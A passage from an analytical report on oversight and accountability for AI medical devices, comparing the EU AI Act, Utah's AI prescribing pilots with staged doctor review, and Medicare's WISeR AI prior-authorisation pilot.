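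Diab and Lotter propose a mandatory checklist for 510(k) summaries. A company that has already done the tests would only have to copy the results into a public document. The checklist would also make the gaps easier to interpret, because companies would have to state, for example, whether they tested performance by sex.

### What European law will add

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs certification by a notified body. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover data quality, bias checks, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Companies must also keep technical documentation and build their systems to record events automatically while in use.

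The logs and the documentation serve different purposes. If the invented kidney score were a certified device, its log might record that version 2.1 raised an alert for a patient at 3.12 a.m. This would help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but not explain why the company had set the threshold at 20%. That explanation belongs in the technical documentation, where the Act's annex requires the company to describe the key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements.

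This is much closer to transparency of development than the model cards or the FDA's public summaries, neither of which has to include the developer's reasons. The company would have to prepare the documentation before selling the product, so it could not easily put off the work until someone complained. But the readers would be notified bodies and public authorities, and a patient whom the score had missed would still have no right to see the reasons for the threshold.

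The EU's AI Act comes on top of its Medical Devices Regulation, which already requires technical documentation and monitoring after a product goes on sale. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 articles on how the two laws fit together. The most frequent complaints were about the regulatory framework. The two laws approach risk management and monitoring differently, and companies are unsure how to combine the paperwork.

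Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into detailed technical instructions. Semedo and colleagues report that none exist yet for AI medical devices, and that some companies use FDA guidance to help them through the European process. Without a standard, one company could document its "key design choices" with a dated comparison of three thresholds, and another with a paragraph saying that clinical experts had approved the design.

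As passed, the Act gave makers of AI medical devices until August 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the deadline until the standards and other support were ready, or until August 2028 at the latest.

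## Government pilots of AI prescribing and treatment approval

Most products in the earlier cases advise a clinician, who then decides what to do. Two US government pilots that started in 2026 give software a larger role. In Utah, AI prescribes medicines, and in six states, private companies use AI to review doctors' requests to treat people on Medicare. Because a government set up each pilot, it could hold the companies accountable through terms that specify what they must report, who checks their decisions, and when officials can step in.

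### Utah's terms for an AI prescriber

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Under one such agreement, AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a medicine they already take. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or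 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the AI can choose only from a short list of acne treatments applied to the skin. In both pilots, doctors check a smaller share of decisions as the number of patients grows.

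| Doctors' role | Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Review every decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Check a sample | Weekly | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Nolla's AI has more to decide than Doctronic's, yet doctors approve its prescriptions in advance for fewer patients. The lower risk of its drugs may justify this, since the wrong acne cream can irritate the skin, while Doctronic's list includes blood thinners.

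Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. Nolla's terms may differ.

Under the agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for running and monitoring the service. Patients harmed by the AI can still sue, and the company must cover any resulting claims against the AI office and the state's licensing division. But as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, the division will not act against it for unlicensed practice. The division also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Mittelstadt counted the threat of losing a licence among the things that hold doctors to account, and Utah has removed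 much of that threat for these renewals.

Before the AI discusses a prescription renewal, Doctronic has to tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this notice and can ask for a human doctor at any point. Callers to Copenhagen's emergency line got no such notice. Doctronic's pilot also lets pharmacists know when a renewal came from AI, and they can refer it to one of the company's doctors.

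Every month the company reports to the AI office how many requests its software accepted and refused, how many of those decisions doctors reviewed, and how often the doctors agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of, and supply extracts from a random sample of cases. The required figures do not include results by patient group.

Either the office or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If the company breaks the terms, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. No error rate automatically stops the pilot. The pilot runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

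The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter of concern on 20 April, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctronic's proposal had described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn, and promised to share the results. If the state had consulted the board first, its doctors could have questioned the drug list or the length of each stage before any patient used the service.

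### What the staged reviews can catch

Suppose an AI gets 1% of its prescriptions wrong. The chance that a random sample of n prescriptions contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Prescriptions checked | Chance of including at least one error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 400 | 98% |

If each patient gets one prescription, there is a 37% chance that Nolla's first 100 patients would include no errors. Finding none would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. The next 400 reviews would very probably include an error, but the patient would already have the prescription by the time it was reviewed. If a doctor then checked 20 prescriptions a week, it would take 15 weeks to reach a 95% chance of seeing an error.

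Doctronic's monthly sample grows with the number of renewals, but so does the number of errors. With 2,000 renewals a month, a 1% error rate would mean 20 mistakes. A 5% sample would include one of them on average, which is too few for the state to determine whether the true rate was 0.5% or 4%.

Doctronic's first 250 patients average little more than one for each drug on the list. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the pilot, describes a stricter rule under which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so this rule would require more than 2,000 checks before the AI acted alone in every class.

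Errors that affect one group are harder to find. Suppose Nolla's AI chose the wrong treatment for 5% of patients with dark skin, and a tenth of its patients had dark skin. The first 100 patients would include about ten with dark skin, and the chance of seeing even one of these errors would be only 40%.

All these figures assume that the doctor recognises a mistake on seeing it. If 1% of prescriptions contain a mistake and reviewers notice only half of them, the chance of catching at least one in 100 prescriptions drops from 63% to 39%. A reviewer who has only the same information as the software may be unable to see some mistakes. For example, the right dose of apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, depends partly on how well the kidneys work. A patient who has not heard about a bad blood test cannot report it, so the AI may renew the old dose and the doctor may agree, in which case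 the renewal would appear as a success in the monthly report.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require access to patients' existing health records, comparing the benefits with how much doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for judging whether the AI is worse than current practice, but the reviews can still reveal an error only if someone has the information to recognise it.

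Staged review is still a sensible way to introduce such a system. If the AI got 10% of prescriptions wrong, doctors would almost certainly notice while reviewing the first 100, before those patients came to harm. But accountability also requires someone to act on the results. Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark, but doesn't set a minimum rate for moving to the next stage.

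### How Medicare pays companies to review treatment

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) brings prior authorisation to traditional Medicare, which has rarely required doctors to ask for approval before treating a patient. Since January 2026, the requirement has applied to more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose one technology company for each state.

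West's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* describes the procedure in Texas, where Cohere Health typically has three days to decide on a prior authorisation request. Its software cannot refuse a request by itself, because a clinician with relevant expertise has to review every refusal. If a request is refused, the patient's doctor can resubmit it and discuss it with a specialist. A doctor who skips prior authorisation faces a review before Medicare pays the bill.

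CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves, up to 20% according to *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. If a company refuses a $5,000 procedure and Medicare never pays for it, the company could earn $1,000. It earns nothing from the savings if it approves the request or if the patient wins an appeal. CMS also scores companies on how promptly and accurately they decide, but EFF found in the agency's reporting guide that a low score reduces payment by only 5–10%, so a low-scoring company would still receive at least $900 of that $1,000.

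The companies therefore earn as much from a wrong refusal as from a right one, unless somebody appeals successfully. This arrangement gives them a reason to look hard for waste, which a fixed fee for each decision would not. But Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews. CMS could have paid the WISeR companies the same way and added a bonus for decisions that independent doctors later judged correct.

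CMS says that clinicians oversee the AI's decisions and that poor performance leads to corrective action. It cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of US health spending. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, Abe Sutton, who directs the agency's innovation centre, argues that Medicare should not pay for clinically inappropriate care and says some early variation in approval rates was to be expected. CMS planned to let doctors skip the process from July if at least 90% of their requests were approved.

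### What CMS told the companies

EFF requested records about WISeR in January 2026 and sued in March, after CMS missed the legal deadline. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. These include requests for information or corrective plans that CMS sent to four of the six companies.

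Hanson quotes CMS's letters to the companies. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Later that month, CMS told Zyter, in Arizona, that it had learned no decision letters had gone out. In Ohio, Innovaccer's website for submitting requests still did not work on 5 February, a month after the original deadline. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payment. In March, it asked Virtix Health, in Washington, about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions".

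Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

The letters show CMS supervising its contractors but, as Hanson points out, do not establish that anyone lost necessary treatment. Other records describe the effects on patients more directly. One request went unanswered for 83 days, and a medical provider in Ohio wrote of patients "calling our offices crying in pain" while they waited. These accounts came through a feedback form, which people with complaints are more likely to fill in, so they cannot show how common such delays were.

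### Approvals in Texas before and after review

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after physician review, PYMNTS reports, citing Washington Post Intelligence. Nonalgorithmic presents these figures alongside the October records, but they were already public in March, so they did not come to light through EFF's lawsuit.

Of every 100 requests, 38 did not get immediate approval, and 22 of those, or 58%, later succeeded. Nonalgorithmic describes this as reviewers reversing more than half of what the machine did not approve, which implies more fault in the software than the figures can show. If the software approves simple cases and sends the rest to a clinician, the 38 were referrals rather than refusals. Humata Health, which handles Oklahoma's requests, says its software works this way. Some requests may also have succeeded because doctors supplied missing documents.

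EFF's complaint compares the Texas rate with the rate in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, where insurers approve more than 92% of requests. But CMS chose the WISeR procedures because it suspected waste, so even reviewers who made no mistakes might approve a smaller share of requests.

The differences between companies are harder to dismiss. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, while Innovaccer (2026) told Ohio doctors that it was approving about 80%. The periods and the mix of requests differ, so the gap does not prove that either company was wrong. CMS could investigate by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals from every state without seeing the software's output or the original decision. The review would also test whether the original clinicians were deferring to the AI.

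### How the public found out

Doctors, journalists and politicians made many of WISeR's problems public before EFF received any records. Senator Cantwell's office published the case of a Washington man whose back pain kept him at home while he waited more than seven weeks for approval of an injection. The senator also published an April survey of 16 hospitals in the state, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported similar complaints in June.

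News that CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan came out shortly before EFF's first release. Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* credits the story to Seattle radio station KUOW and calls the order the agency's first acknowledgment of WISeR's failures. But CMS had demanded a similar plan from Innovaccer in February. The lawsuit added evidence of how early CMS knew about the problems, how many companies were involved and what CMS had told them.

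| | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | WISeR |
|---|---|---|
| Main record of performance | Monthly counts of decisions, doctors' agreement with them, complaints and harm | Requests, decision times, refusals, resubmissions and appeals |
| Who receives it | The state AI office; the medical board gets the benchmark results | CMS |
| What the government published | The agreement, the company's proposal and drug list, and the board's letter with the state's reply | The request for applications and guidance for doctors |
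| What the lawsuit released | No lawsuit was involved | Contracts, status reports and compliance letters |
| Who can stop the pilot | The office or the company | CMS or Congress |

Utah was more open about its terms, and the public has been able to read about the board's objections without a lawsuit. But people outside the state government do not automatically see the monthly reports, so the public has not been able to follow how often doctors disagree with the AI. The agreement with Doctronic states that the state's public records law may require the reports' release, so a journalist could request them.

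In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. According to Hanson, the temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December.

### What is known about how the systems were built

In its proposal, Doctronic describes several AI programs working together and says it trained its system on established medical protocols. The company promises to log every decision point in a prescription renewal. Like the logs the EU's AI Act requires, this record would not explain the company's design choices, such as which answers should send a case to a doctor.

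The proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations as evidence of accuracy. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also tested the treatment of new complaints, which involves different mistakes from renewing a drug someone has taken for years. Doctronic plans regular updates to its clinical guidelines and safety settings, but the agreement does not require doctors to restart their reviews when the software changes.

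Before the Utah pilot, Nolla Health (2025) said it had treated more than 50,000 patients abroad, but that figure does not show how often its AI chose the right treatment.

The most informative record of WISeR's development is a warning that Innovaccer sent CMS about a month before the launch. The company said it would start with software it had not fully tested, and blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and too little time to test the whole process with doctors. It planned to approve every request until the software was ready, saying that "auto-affirming is the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start. The warning is public only because EFF sued, and it lets outsiders see who made a choice, when and why, which is rare in any of the cases.

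EFF also asked for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias or invented information. EFF's list of the released documents includes applications from 66 companies, the criteria CMS used to choose among them and a guide to its audits, but no such test results. EFF also says that little is known about the data the companies used to train their systems. The federal model card, now repealed for health record software, would at least have made that gap visible.
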